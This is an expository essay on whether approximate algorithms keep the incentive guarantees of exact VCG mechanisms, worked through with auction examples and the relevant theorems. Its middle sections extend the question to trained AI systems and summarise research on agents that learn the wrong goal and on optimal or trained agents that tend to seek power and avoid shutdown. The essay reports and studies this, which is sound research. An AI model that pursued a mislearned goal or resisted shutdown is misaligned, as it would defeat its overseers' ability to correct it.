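# Whether approximate optimisers keep the incentive properties of exact ones

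## Truthfulness, exact optimisation and three kinds of approximation

Mechanism design, a branch of economics and computer science, studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-writer does not. An auctioneer does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, and a government selling radio licences does not know what each telephone company could earn from them. The bidders do know, and they may lie. Roughgarden (2016), in *Mechanism Design Basics*, calls the field "the science of rule-making". The field's best-known product is a family of rules under which no one can gain by lying.

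Those rules require a computer to find the best possible outcome exactly, and often it can't. An auction of several hundred items may be too big to solve, and developers don't solve for an AI system's behaviour at all; they train the system until its score is good enough. It therefore matters whether a small error in the optimisation weakens a guarantee about incentives slightly or makes it fail altogether. Computer scientists have studied this question for auctions since 1999. The question is newer for AI systems, and partly different.

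### Mechanisms and honest reports

A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome and payments. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) uses the standard set-up, in which each participant i has a monetary value vᵢ(o) for every possible outcome o, and only i knows these values. When a single item is for sale, each bidder's values reduce to one number, which Goldner's lecture notes *Mechanism Design Basics* (2023) define as the most the bidder is willing to pay.

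A participant's utility is its value for the outcome plus the money it receives, uᵢ = vᵢ(o) + pᵢ, with pᵢ negative when the participant pays. This leaves out tight budgets and risk aversion, which real bidders have. Welfare is the sum of all participants' values for the outcome. It excludes payments because they only transfer money between parties. A mechanism that maximises welfare need not maximise the seller's revenue.

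A mechanism is truthful if honest reporting gives each participant the highest utility it can get, whatever the others report. "Incentive compatible" and "strategyproof" usually mean the same thing. The condition is strong because a participant can know what to do without predicting what the others will report. Bayesian truthfulness is weaker because it requires honesty to be best only on average over the others' private information, assuming they are honest too.

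The second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey described in 1961, is the simplest truthful mechanism. Everyone submits a sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. In Nisan and Ronen's example, Alice values the item at $2m, Bob at $1.7m and Carol at $1m. If all three bid their true values, Alice wins, pays $1.7m and gains $0.3m.

Suppose Alice underbids at $1.6m, hoping for a bargain. Bob then wins and she gets nothing. Bidding $1.8m would not have helped her either, because Bob's bid sets the price she pays. Suppose instead that Bob overbids at $2.1m. He wins, pays Alice's $2m for something he values at $1.7m, and loses $0.3m.

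More generally, suppose a bidder values the item at v and the highest rival bid is B. Winning is worth v − B regardless of what the bidder bid, so it wants to win when v is above B and lose when v is below B, and bidding exactly v ensures both. If winners paid their own bids, Alice would gain nothing by winning with an honest bid, and she would have to guess how low she could bid and still beat Bob.

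### The VCG mechanism, and where exactness enters

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea from one item to any set of outcomes. It collects the reported values w, picks the outcome k(w) with the highest reported welfare, and pays each participant

pᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(k(w)) + hᵢ(w₋ᵢ).

The sum is what everyone else claims the chosen outcome is worth to them. The second term, hᵢ, can be any function of w₋ᵢ, the other participants' reports. The usual choice is to subtract the most welfare the others could have had without i, so that each participant pays the loss it causes the others. In the three-bidder auction, Bob would have had the item without Alice, so her presence costs the others $1.7m and she pays that amount. Bob and Carol don't affect the outcome, so they pay nothing. These are the same payments as in the second-price auction.

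To see why honesty is best in general, put the payment into the formula for utility:

uᵢ = vᵢ(k(w)) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(k(w)) + hᵢ(w₋ᵢ).

The first two terms add up to total welfare, with participant i counted at its true value and the others at their reported values. Participant i cannot affect the last term, so it does best when the mechanism picks the outcome that maximises this total. The mechanism does exactly that if i reports honestly. A lie makes it maximise a different total, and the resulting outcome can't be better for i.

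Only the final step of the proof requires the algorithm k to find the true maximum. The identity between utility and welfare holds for any k, as Nisan and Ronen show in a two-line lemma. With a weaker algorithm, participants still want high welfare, but an honest report no longer guarantees it, and a lie may lead the algorithm to an outcome with higher welfare.

### Why the best outcome is often out of reach

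With one item for sale, finding the best outcome means finding the highest bid. A combinatorial auction sells many items at once and lets bidders put values on packages, which is useful when items are worth more together or partly replace one another. Nisan and Ronen's example is a buyer who would pay $200 for a television, $150 for a video recorder, $450 for the pair, and only $200 for two recorders.

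Now a second buyer joins, who wants only the television and values it at $350. Of the four ways to allocate the two items, the best gives the recorder to the first buyer and the television to the second, for a welfare of $500. Under VCG the second buyer pays $300, because the first buyer would get $450 of value if alone and now gets $150. The second buyer therefore gains $50. If it had reported a value of only $290, the first buyer would have received both items and the second buyer would have gained nothing.

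An auction with ten bidders and thirty items has 10³⁰ possible allocations. A computer that checked a billion a second would need around thirty trillion years to check them all. Each bidder would also have to report values for about a billion packages of items.

Finding the allocation with the highest welfare is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a huge family of problems for which nobody has found a method that is both always correct and reasonably fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. In an auction of m items, even guaranteeing welfare within a factor slightly better than √m of the best is NP-hard. With 100 items, that would mean guaranteeing little more than a tenth of the achievable welfare. These results describe the worst case. Software solves many large auctions, and small or well-structured ones can be perfectly solvable.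 But a designer who wants a rule that runs reasonably fast on every input has to accept an approximate algorithm or restrict the problem.

### Three things that can fall short

"Approximation" can mean that the mechanism's algorithm is approximate. The auctioneer runs a heuristic, a fast method that is not guaranteed to find the best outcome, while the theory assumes that bidders are capable of exploiting its weaknesses.

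Approximation can also mean that the participants optimise imperfectly. Even when the rule is exactly truthful, bidders may misunderstand it, distrust it, or not know their own values for a billion packages. Some mechanisms are only ε-truthful, meaning that no participant can gain more than ε by misreporting. This bound does not determine whether anyone will misreport.

Finally, an AI system may optimise its objective only approximately. A developer specifies an objective (a reward, score or loss), and training adjusts the system until it scores well. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, note that training has finite optimisation power and will not always find the exact optimum. They model the result of training as an arbitrary policy (a full plan for how to act in each situation) whose score is within ε of the maximum.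 Because the policy is otherwise arbitrary, ε limits how much score the agent gives up but does not directly limit what the agent does.

These shortfalls can occur together, as when a company enters a trained bidding agent in an auction that runs on a heuristic, but they need different theories. The VCG proof assumes participants who already want something and choose their reports to get it. With a trained system, one of the open questions is what it wants, if "wants" is the right word.

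### An incentive is not yet a behaviour

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines incentives in terms of optimal policies. It represents a decision problem as a causal diagram linking the agent's decision, the variables in its environment and the utility it is meant to maximise. There is a "response incentive" on a variable if every optimal policy responds to changes in it. There is an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if, under every optimal policy, the decision's influence on that variable affects expected utility.

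Their running example is a system that recommends posts and scores a point for each click. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks. Because a path runs from the decision through opinions to the score, the diagram allows an incentive to manipulate opinions. The proposed fix is to score the system on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes both the path and the incentive. The system might still shift opinions as a side effect, which the definition deliberately leaves out.

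None of this involves training, so an analyst can work out the incentives of a recommender that nobody has built. To predict what a real recommender will do, the analyst has to assume that it acts as an optimal policy would. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) make a similar assumption openly in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, where they propose using mechanism design on AI agents. In their example, two agents each want as much cake as possible, a human wants an even split, and making the cutter choose second produces one. The rule is guaranteed to work for agents that maximise cake, but not for an agent that training has left with some other goal.

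In well-documented cases, agents have learned a goal other than the one they were trained to pursue. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game in which the agent was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin, so the objective was correct. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, which had nearly always led to the coin in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish this failure from specification gaming, where the designers wrote down the wrong objective.

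Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an agent can pursue the wrong goal and lose very little score in training. For example, a mouse might search mazes for cheese that is in the top-left corner in 99 of 100 training mazes. If scores run from 0 to 1, a mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so it counts as near-optimal for any ε of 0.01 or more. But if the cheese is moved in every maze, the same mouse fails in nearly all of them. The objective rewards reaching the cheese wherever it is, so an exactly optimal mouse would also reach it in the remaining training maze, but a near-optimal mouse need not.

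An agent's behaviour can depend on its training history as well as its final objective. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, most of them in two stages with different targets. They then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it went to. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. Where the two targets shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly. These were small networks in toy mazes, but knowing their last objective was not enough to predict what they would do in new mazes.

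Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, goes further and disputes that trained agents pursue reward at all. He argues that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for binning rubbish becomes better at noticing and binning rubbish, but need not care about the reward itself. Theorems show that certain learning algorithms converge on the reward-maximising policy, but Turner objects that these theorems require far more exploration than any real agent does, since an agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. The essay covers only policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, and its conclusion is contested even there, since such a method can produce a network that itself learns to seek reward. It seems safe to make the narrower claim that selecting for a high score in training does not settle what the resulting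 system pursues.

Some results about optimal policies can still be useful for trained agents, because they can be rebuilt on other premises. Earlier theorems showed that for most reward functions an optimal policy keeps its options open and avoids shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop optimality and derive a similar tendency from a different property, roughly that changes to a decision procedure's parameters can redirect it towards many different outcomes. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) instead assumes that the agent learns some goal, and that training picks this goal at random from those consistent with the training rewards. Both papers replace optimality with an assumption about the decision procedure or its training, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

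### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof covers every case that meets its premises, including systems that don't exist yet. Everitt and colleagues can rule out an incentive from the shape of a diagram without knowing any of the quantities in it, though they acknowledge that the diagram doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger. A theorem may also establish only that something is possible. The mouse theorem, for example, shows that some near-optimal policy runs to the corner, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues state explicitly that it leaves open which policies training tends to find.

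Agents trained in the ordinary way on randomly drawn mazes kept running to the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a variant where the misleading cue was a dish, 1% was enough to prevent the error. These thresholds had to be found by training agents, because no theorem gives them. They do not necessarily hold for larger systems or other tasks, which is the standing weakness of experiments on trained systems.

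Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that near-optimal agents avoid the failure under a different objective, minimax regret, which minimises a policy's largest shortfall from the best achievable score. In the same experiments, training methods that aim at this objective did better in most tests but still failed in some. These failures do not contradict the theorem, because the methods did not always get close enough to the optimum for it to apply.

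Simulations are useful for estimating the size of an effect when the participants are too complicated for a proof. A researcher specifies how participants behave, runs the mechanism many times and measures the welfare lost, as Carroll and Grosu did in 2005 for computers that share out tasks. The estimate is only as reliable as the researcher's assumptions about behaviour.

Field records come from markets with real money and participants who choose their own strategies, so they can show that an approximate system works in practice, or that people game it. But they don't include participants' private values. An analyst who sees Alice bid $1.6m cannot tell from the bid whether she values the item at $1.6m or bid less than she thinks it is worth. Markets also rarely run an exact and an approximate rule side by side, so it is hard to attribute any misreporting to the approximation.

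## Proofs that approximation usually breaks truthfulness

When a VCG mechanism uses an approximate algorithm, the last step of the usual argument for honesty fails. That alone doesn't prove that anyone can gain by lying, since another argument might still work. But for nearly every approximate algorithm an auctioneer would want to use, no other argument works, and a small example shows why.

### A greedy rule with VCG payments

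A seller has ten identical units, and each of three bidders wants a fixed number of them or nothing. The seller knows how many units each bidder wants but not how much the bidder values them. Dobzinski and Nisan (2014) point out in *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions* that choosing which orders to fill is the knapsack problem of packing a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable set of objects.

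| Bidder | Value | Units wanted | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 2.0 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| C | 8.5 | 5 | 1.7 |

Filling B's and C's orders gives the highest welfare, 17.5. A common shortcut, the greedy rule, ranks the orders by value per unit and fills each one that still fits. It fills A's order first, which leaves four units, too few for B or C, so welfare is only 12.

If the greedy rule uses VCG payments, A pays the 17.5 that B and C lost, because the rule would have filled their orders without A. A reported honestly and is 5.5 worse off than if it had stayed away. It could have avoided this loss by lying and bidding anything below 10.8. A would then have ranked behind B, B's and C's orders would have used up all ten units, and A would have paid nothing.

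B and C can gain too, by overbidding. If B bids 10.5, its order ranks first, A's order no longer fits and C's does. B pays 3.5, which is the 12 that A lost minus the 8.5 that C gained. B values its units at 9, so it also makes 5.5, and C can make 5.5 in the same way. The profits are equal because each bidder's profit moves one for one with total welfare, and each of these lies raises welfare from 12 to 17.5.

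But underbidding can also hurt A. If C values its units at only 1, filling A's order is the best choice, and an honest A wins, pays 10 and gains 2. If A underbids in this case, it gains nothing and welfare drops to 10. A should therefore bid below 10.8 in the earlier case and above it in this one, but it doesn't know which case it is in, so no bid is best whatever the others report. Nisan and Ronen find the same in an even simpler auction, where a faulty algorithm sells a single item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. The highest bidder wants to lower its bid to come second, the bidder it displaces then wants to bid below it, and the result depends on what the bidders believe about one another.

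Methods more refined than greedy packing have the same problem. Nisan (2014), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, describes two bidders who compete for two identical items. Each values one item at 1.9 and both at 3.1, so the best outcome is one item each. An algorithm that first rounds values down to whole numbers treats these as 1 and 3, and gives both items to one bidder, who pays 3.1 and gains nothing. If that bidder had claimed to value one item at 3, the algorithm would have split the items and the bidder would have gained 0.7. Fast algorithms for multi-unit auctions use this kind of rounding to get arbitrarily close to the optimum.

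Preventing A from losing money when it bids honestly is easier than removing its incentive to lie. Nisan and Ronen rerun the algorithm with each bidder's values set to zero in turn and keep the best outcome found, which guarantees that honest bidders never lose money. In the example, this even finds the optimum, because the run without A fills B's and C's orders. But suppose a fourth bidder also wants six units and values them at 11.5. Removing A then lets the fourth bidder win, so none of the extra runs fills B's and C's orders together, and B can still gain 5.5 by overbidding.

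### Exact optimisation over fewer outcomes

Some approximate algorithms stay truthful with VCG payments. Suppose the seller decides in advance to fill only the order with the highest value. Then no one can gain by lying. A wins, pays B's 9 and gains 3. To beat A, B would have to bid more than 12 and then pay 12 for units it values at 9.

An algorithm like this is maximal in range, meaning that it optimises exactly, but only over a set of outcomes that the designer fixed beforehand. The usual VCG proof then applies, with "the best outcome" replaced by "the best outcome in the range".

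On these bids the one-order rule and the greedy rule both choose A, with the same welfare of 12, but only the one-order rule is truthful. Distance from the optimum therefore can't determine whether a rule is truthful. The greedy rule fills B's and C's orders together on some inputs, so a well-chosen lie can produce that outcome, whereas the one-order rule never fills both.

Nisan and Ronen prove that if a VCG-based mechanism for combinatorial auctions is truthful, its algorithm must be maximal in range on every input where no two allocations tie in welfare, as is the case for almost all inputs. On the remaining inputs, the algorithm still reaches the same welfare as some maximal-in-range algorithm. A designer who wants VCG payments and honest bidders can therefore choose only the algorithm's range.

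This needs proof because truthfulness only rules out gains by one bidder acting alone. An algorithm might conceivably get stuck at a poor allocation that several bidders could improve by changing their reports together, but that no single bidder could. Nisan and Ronen exclude this possibility by replacing the bidders' reports one at a time.

Suppose a mechanism is truthful, but for some true values v its algorithm does not pick y, the best allocation in its range. Since y is in the range, the algorithm picks y for some other set of reports, w. Nisan and Ronen construct a third set, z, in which each bidder has the same values as in v, except that it puts an enormous value on any package containing what it receives under y.

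If the bidders switch from w to z one by one, the algorithm must keep picking y at each step. A bidder whose true values are those in z could get y by reporting its values from w, so honesty must leave it at least as well off. Because it places an enormous value on its share of y, the outcome under honesty must also include that share. If this outcome is not y, it must therefore be better than y for the other bidders taken together. But then a bidder whose true values are those in w would gain by reporting those in z, because it would still receive at least its share of y and would benefit from the others' improvement through its payment. That would contradict truthfulness, so the algorithm still picks y when everyone reports z.

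The bidders then switch from z to v, again one by one. At every step y remains the best allocation in the range. If the algorithm stopped choosing y at some step, the bidder who had just switched would gain by going back to its report from z, which would restore y. Truthfulness rules this out too, so the algorithm must choose y when everyone reports v, which contradicts the assumption that it did not.

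The same steps show who would lie under the greedy rule. The outcome y fills B's and C's orders, so in z, B and C bid enormous amounts and A bids zero. Restoring B's bid to 9 and C's to 8.5 changes nothing. Restoring A's bid to 12 then changes the outcome so that only A's order is filled, and A would rather have kept its bid at zero, which is the underbid from the example. If A's bid is restored first and C's last, the outcome changes when C's bid is restored, and C would rather have kept its enormous bid, which is the overbid from the example.

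### What a restricted range costs

A range that omits some outcomes will sometimes omit an obviously good one. If A does not bid, the one-order rule fills B's order and leaves five units unsold, even though C wants exactly five and nobody else wants them.

Nisan and Ronen's second theorem is that any truthful VCG-based mechanism for combinatorial auctions that doesn't optimise exactly will, on some input, fail to give an item to the only bidder who wants it. The proof starts with an allocation that the algorithm can't produce and supposes that each bidder wants only the items it would get in that allocation. No two bidders want the same item, but because the algorithm can't produce the allocation, at least one bidder fails to get an item that only it wants. Nisan and Ronen believe, but don't prove, that greedy methods, local search and most other natural algorithms never deny a bidder an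 item that nobody else wants. If they are right, none of those algorithms is truthful with VCG payments.

The damage is worse when the aim is to minimise costs. Suppose an operator has to send a message over one of two privately owned routes, which cost their owners 3 and 5, and its algorithm picks the one that costs 5. The owner of that route then claims a cost of 1,000. If the algorithm responded by switching to the cheaper route, the owner would profit from exaggerating, because under VCG payments its profit rises as the total cost falls. A truthful mechanism must therefore stay with the expensive route, even when the cost really is 1,000 or any other number. Nisan and Ronen prove that, for a broad class of problems including shortest paths and broadcasts over a network, a truthful VCG-based mechanism is either exactly optimal or, on some inputs, arbitrarily far from optimal. They allow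 that such a mechanism might do well on typical inputs.

In auctions a limited range has a less drastic effect. With n bidders, giving everything to the highest bidder always achieves at least 1/n of the best welfare. How far a designer can improve on this depends on the auction. Dobzinski and Nisan study sales of identical units in which bidders name prices for several different quantities. Ignoring incentives, an algorithm can come within any fraction ε of the best welfare in time that grows only polynomially as ε shrinks. They show that no truthful mechanism with VCG payments can match this, unless NP-hard problems can be solved exactly and quickly. If such a mechanism can learn bidders' values only by asking questions, it needs exponentially many to guarantee more than half of the best welfare, even with two bidders.

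Dobzinski (2018), in *A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms*, constructs a case where requiring truthfulness worsens the achievable approximation without limit. A seller must hand out all of m identical items to two bidders, each of whom has one secret quantity that they may value more than a larger one. If the mechanism's range (the set of allocations it can output) omits even one split of the items, the bidders may value that split highly and every other split at zero. Any approximation guarantee therefore requires the full range, which means exact optimisation, and that takes far too much communication. A fast algorithm that ignores incentives can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. The setting is artificial, as Dobzinski says, but the result covers every deterministic truthful mechanism in it, not only those with VCG payments.

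Nisan and Ronen's theorems cover only VCG payments and a weighted variant. The greedy rule would be truthful under a different payment rule, in which A would pay 10.8, the lowest bid with which it would still have won. This works because each bidder has only one secret value. Where bidders have many, as in combinatorial auctions, VCG and its weighted variant were the only general methods known when Nisan and Ronen wrote.

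The proofs also need values or costs without an upper limit. The replacement argument uses a bid large enough to outweigh everything else in the auction, and the argument about routes lets a cost rise without limit. Real bidders' values are bounded, and Nisan and Ronen did not know whether their theorems hold for bounded values or for algorithms that make random choices. Randomness does help in Dobzinski's artificial setting, where a truthful mechanism that picks one bidder at random and offers it either all the items or its secret quantity guarantees half of the best welfare on average.

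### How much a lie can gain

A mechanism is not truthful if even one bidder could gain one cent by misreporting on one input. In practice, how much a bidder could gain matters more than whether any gain is possible, and the VCG identity limits that amount.

Count bidder i at its true values and the others at their reported values. Let OPT be the highest welfare any outcome achieves on this count, and ALG the welfare the algorithm achieves when i is honest. An honest report earns i a utility of ALG + hᵢ, where hᵢ is the part of the payment that i can't influence. A lie leads to some outcome with a welfare of at most OPT, so it earns at most OPT + hᵢ. Subtracting one from the other gives

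gain from lying ≤ OPT − ALG.

In the greedy auction this limit is 17.5 − 12 = 5.5, and all three bidders can reach it. For the one-order rule the limit is also 5.5, but the actual gain is zero. The welfare gap is an upper bound on the gain from misreporting and can greatly overstate it.

If an algorithm always comes within a fixed amount δ of the optimum, its VCG-based mechanism is δ-truthful. A small error in optimisation then causes only a small temptation, provided that "small" means a small sum of money. Guarantees for approximation algorithms are usually percentages, however. Kothari, Parkes and Suri (2005), in *Approximately-Strategyproof and Tractable Multi-Unit Auctions*, work out what these imply. If ALG is at least OPT/(1 + ε), the gain from lying is at most

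OPT − OPT/(1 + ε) = ε/(1 + ε) × OPT.

With ε at 1%, a bidder can gain up to about 1% of the auction's total welfare. Suppose a thousand bidders each stand to receive goods they value at $10,000. Total welfare is then $10m, and a single bidder can gain at most about $99,000, nearly ten times the value of its goods.

VCG payments charge each bidder for its effect on all the others, so a bidder can gain more from misreporting than its whole stake in the auction. Suppose the greedy seller faces one bidder who values a single unit at 3 and another who wants all ten units and values them at 20 in total. The rule fills the small order and charges the small bidder 20. By underbidding, that bidder avoids a loss of 17 on a unit it values at 3. The algorithm's error here is much larger than 1%, but in a big enough auction even 1% of the total value is more than a small bidder has at stake.

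Nisan is wary of approximate truthfulness in general because profits and payments are differences between totals, and good approximations of two totals can give a terrible approximation of their difference. Under exact VCG, a bidder who adds $2,000 to a total of $10m makes a profit of $2,000. A 1% error in the total is $100,000, fifty times that profit.

The bound of Kothari and colleagues is more useful than this suggests, because the seller in their auction can choose ε. Their auction is for buying or selling identical units, such as surplus computers or circuit boards, and bidders submit price schedules with minimum or maximum quantities. The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to 1/ε. Keeping any gain below $100 in the thousand-bidder auction would require an ε of about 0.001%, which takes roughly a thousand times as much computing as 1% and may well be practical. The seller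 in a combinatorial auction can't reduce ε in this way, because even a crude approximation can't be guaranteed in reasonable time in the worst case.

Kothari and colleagues do not bound how much lying could reduce welfare. They note that under VCG payments, a bidder gains from lying only if the lie raises the total of that bidder's true value and the others' reported values. If everyone else is honest, such a lie also raises welfare. But when several bidders lie, each is raising a total that includes the others' false values, and the allocation can end up worse than if everyone had been honest. Kothari and colleagues expect honest bidding because they assume bidders either don't care about gains from lying that fall below the bound or know too little about their rivals to find them. Both assumptions are plausible for an occasional bidder in a large auction, but less so for a firm that meets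 the same competitors every week.

### The second-chance mechanism

Bidders in a VCG-based mechanism lie only to help the algorithm, so Nisan and Ronen responded to their own theorems by proposing a mechanism that lets bidders help it openly. In this second-chance mechanism, each bidder submits its values together with an "appeal", a small program that takes everyone's reports and returns an altered set for the algorithm to try. The mechanism runs the algorithm on the original reports and on every altered set. It evaluates all the resulting outcomes using the original reports, chooses the best, and applies VCG payments to it.

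In the greedy auction, A could report its true value of 12 and add an appeal that tries a bid of 10 instead. If C's value is 8.5, the appeal produces the allocation to B and C, and the mechanism adopts it. If C's value is 1, the appeal produces a worse allocation, so the mechanism ignores it and A wins. A's profits are then as follows.

| What A submits | C's value is 8.5 | C's value is 1 |
|---|---|---|
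| Bid of 12 | −5.5 | 2 |
| Bid of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bid of 12 and an appeal that tries 10 | 0 | 2 |

In both cases, the appeal does as well as the better of the two bids, so A no longer has to guess. If all bidders report honestly, welfare is at least as high as it would be with the algorithm alone. Each appeal has a time limit, so the total computing time grows only in proportion to the number of bidders.

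The mechanism still uses VCG payments, so the impossibility theorems apply to it. Unless the appeals happen to find the best outcome in the algorithm's range, some bidder could have gained from a different submission. Nisan and Ronen therefore replace ordinary truthfulness, which rules out all profitable lies, with a weaker standard. They call an action "feasibly dominant" if the bidder isn't aware of any situation in which another action would serve it better.

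An honest, feasibly dominant action provably exists for a bidder that has studied only how the algorithm responds to reports, and whose calculations fit within the time limit. Such a bidder can put any lie it was considering into its appeal. The mechanism then compares every outcome the lie could have produced with the honest one, using the bidder's true values, so the bidder can't do better by lying outright.

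The proof leaves out what a bidder may know about its rivals' appeals. Suppose B knows that C's appeal contains an excellent search program, which works best when B's reported value is high. B might then gain by exaggerating its value. Putting the lie in its own appeal wouldn't have the same effect, because B's appeal changes only the input to the algorithm, not the input to C's appeal. Nisan and Ronen acknowledge this problem but consider such knowledge unlikely, since the space of possible appeals is huge and has no apparent structure. That seems reasonable for a single auction among strangers. But rivals' appeals could become predictable in a repeated auction, or in one where most bidders buy their appeals from the same software firm.

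Nisan and Ronen have a partial answer for better-informed bidders. If a bidder has explored a limited family of rival appeals, it can include them all in its own appeal and still report honestly, but the mechanism must allow each appeal roughly the square of the time the bidder spent exploring. The result doesn't cover bidders with more computing power than the auctioneer is willing to match. In a later survey, Nisan is sceptical of relying on lies being hard to find. He argues that it isn't clear how to define truthfulness for bidders with limited computing power, when different algorithms take different times on different inputs.

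Writing an appeal also takes effort, which the model leaves out. In the greedy auction, A, B and C would all benefit from an appeal that finds the allocation to B and C, and each might leave the work to the others. Only experiments can settle whether real bidders would write good appeals and report honestly, and Nisan and Ronen stress that nobody had yet run any on their mechanism. The nearest evidence they cite is a 1989 study by Banks, Ledyard and Porter of auctions in which bidders could improve a provisional allocation over several rounds. Those auctions did relatively well, and Nisan and Ronen suggest that their own argument for honesty may partly explain why.

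## Proofs that some approximate methods stay truthful

Bidders have a reason to lie under the greedy rule only because VCG payments tie each bidder's profit to total welfare. If a bidder's profit depends only on its own order, the same rule becomes truthful, even though its allocations are no better.

### Threshold prices

In the ten-unit auction, the greedy rule fills only A's order, and A would still win with any bid above 10.8. This cutoff is A's threshold price. Suppose the seller charges each winner its threshold price and losers nothing.

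A then pays 10.8 for units it values at 12, a gain of 1.2. Bidding less doesn't lower the price, which depends only on B's bid and the sizes of the orders, and A would lose its units if it bid below 10.8. B could overtake A by bidding more than 10, but would then pay 10 for units it values at 9. C would also have to pay 10, for units it values at 8.5. No bidder gains by lying, but welfare is 12 out of a possible 17.5.

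The guarantee covers only bidders who act alone. If B and C both bid 10.5, they both win and neither pays anything, because once one of them ranks ahead of A, A's order can no longer be filled and the other would win with any bid. Exact VCG is also vulnerable to this kind of collusion.

Threshold prices make any monotone rule truthful. A rule is monotone if a winner who raises its bid still wins. The greedy rule is monotone because a higher bid moves an order up the ranking, which leaves fewer orders ahead of it to use up the units.

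To see why this is enough, take a bidder with one private value v and hold the other bids fixed. Under a monotone rule, the bidder wins with any bid above some threshold t and loses with any bid below it, and the bidder's own bid doesn't affect t. The argument for the second-price auction therefore applies, with t in place of the highest rival bid. Winning is worth v − t, and an honest bid wins when that is positive and loses when it is negative. The argument doesn't depend on welfare, so it holds however far the rule is from the optimum.

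Monotonicity is also necessary, because no payment rule can make a non-monotone algorithm truthful. Suppose a bidder would win with a bid of x but lose with a higher bid of y, and let d be how much more it pays with the winning bid than with the losing one. If its value is x, it will bid honestly only if winning is worth the extra payment, so x must be at least d. If its value is y, it will bid honestly only if it doesn't prefer to win by bidding x, so y can be at most d. Then y can't be higher than x, which contradicts the assumption that it is.

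Hartline and Lucier (2009), in *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, give the general form of this theorem, which they take from the economist Roger Myerson. If x(v) is a bidder's chance of winning with a bid of v, honesty is best if and only if x never falls as v rises and the expected payment is

p(v) = v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz,

plus a constant that is usually zero. When the chance jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold t, the integral is v − t and the winner pays t.

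An almost perfect algorithm can still fail this test. A program might always find the best allocation in the ten-unit auction, except that a bug makes it ignore B whenever B bids between 9.6 and 9.8. With VCG payments, B pays 3.5 when it wins. If B's value is 9.7, an honest bid earns it nothing and a bid of 9.5 earns it 6.2. No other payment rule can fix this, because the program isn't monotone. The greedy rule misses nearly a third of the available welfare in the same auction, but it is monotone, so it can be truthful.

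In some auctions, requiring monotonicity does not worsen the welfare guarantee a fast algorithm can achieve. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham studied combinatorial auctions in which each bidder wants one particular package. *Single-Parameter Combinatorial Auctions with Partially Public Valuations* (Goel, Karande and Wang, 2010) reports that Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham's truthful mechanism guarantees about 1/√m of the best welfare with m items, which is essentially the limit that NP-hardness sets for any fast algorithm.

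Other good algorithms aren't monotone, and Goel and colleagues deal with one such case, in which advertisers bid for television slots. The broadcaster knows how many different viewers each set of slots reaches, and only each advertiser's value per viewer is private. The standard greedy algorithm is not monotone when each extra slot reaches fewer new viewers than the last.

Their remedy converts any approximation algorithm into a maximal-in-range one. Before looking at the bids, the broadcaster runs the algorithm on n invented cases, where n is the number of advertisers. In case j, j advertisers value viewers equally and the rest value them at zero. The resulting allocations form the range. The broadcaster then picks the best of them for the real bids, giving larger audiences to higher bidders. One of the invented cases is always similar enough to the real one to preserve at least 1/ln n of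 the algorithm's original guarantee. With 100 advertisers, that is a little over a fifth, though a slower version of the method loses only a constant factor.

### Lotteries over outcomes

When bidders have many private values, a single threshold no longer describes what they want, and the main tool left is a maximal-in-range mechanism, which optimises exactly over a range of outcomes fixed in advance. *Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms* (Dughmi, Fu and Kleinberg, 2009) calls this the only known general-purpose technique for such problems. Assuming a standard conjecture about computational complexity, the paper proves a limit on the technique for the well-studied kinds of valuation that make even a two-bidder auction hard to solve almost optimally. No fast maximal-in-range mechanism for k bidders can then guarantee noticeably more than 1/k of the best welfare, and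 giving everything to the highest bidder already guarantees 1/k.

This is because a range that beats 1/k must contain every way of dividing some fairly large subset of the items among some of the bidders. If those bidders care only about those items, the mechanism has to solve their smaller auction exactly, which is itself too hard.

The same limit applies when each bidder values a set of items at the sum of their individual values, capped at a budget. Algorithms that need not be truthful can come arbitrarily close to the best welfare. With ten bidders, a fast maximal-in-range mechanism can't guarantee much more than 10% of it.

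In *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, Dobzinski and Dughmi (2009) avoid some of these limits by using a range that consists of lotteries over outcomes. The mechanism picks the lottery with the highest expected welfare, draws an outcome from it and charges VCG payments. The usual proof of truthfulness still works, with expected welfare in place of welfare.

For identical units, fast mechanisms that choose from a fixed range of allocations can guarantee no more than half of the best welfare. Dobzinski and Dughmi's mechanism chooses from a range of lotteries instead, and comes within any chosen fraction ε of the optimum in time polynomial in 1/ε. Each lottery carries out one allocation with some probability and otherwise sells nothing, so an allocation worth 100 with a 98% chance of going ahead counts as 98. With carefully chosen probabilities, the mechanism can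 quickly find the exact best lottery in the range, which nobody can do for the allocations themselves.

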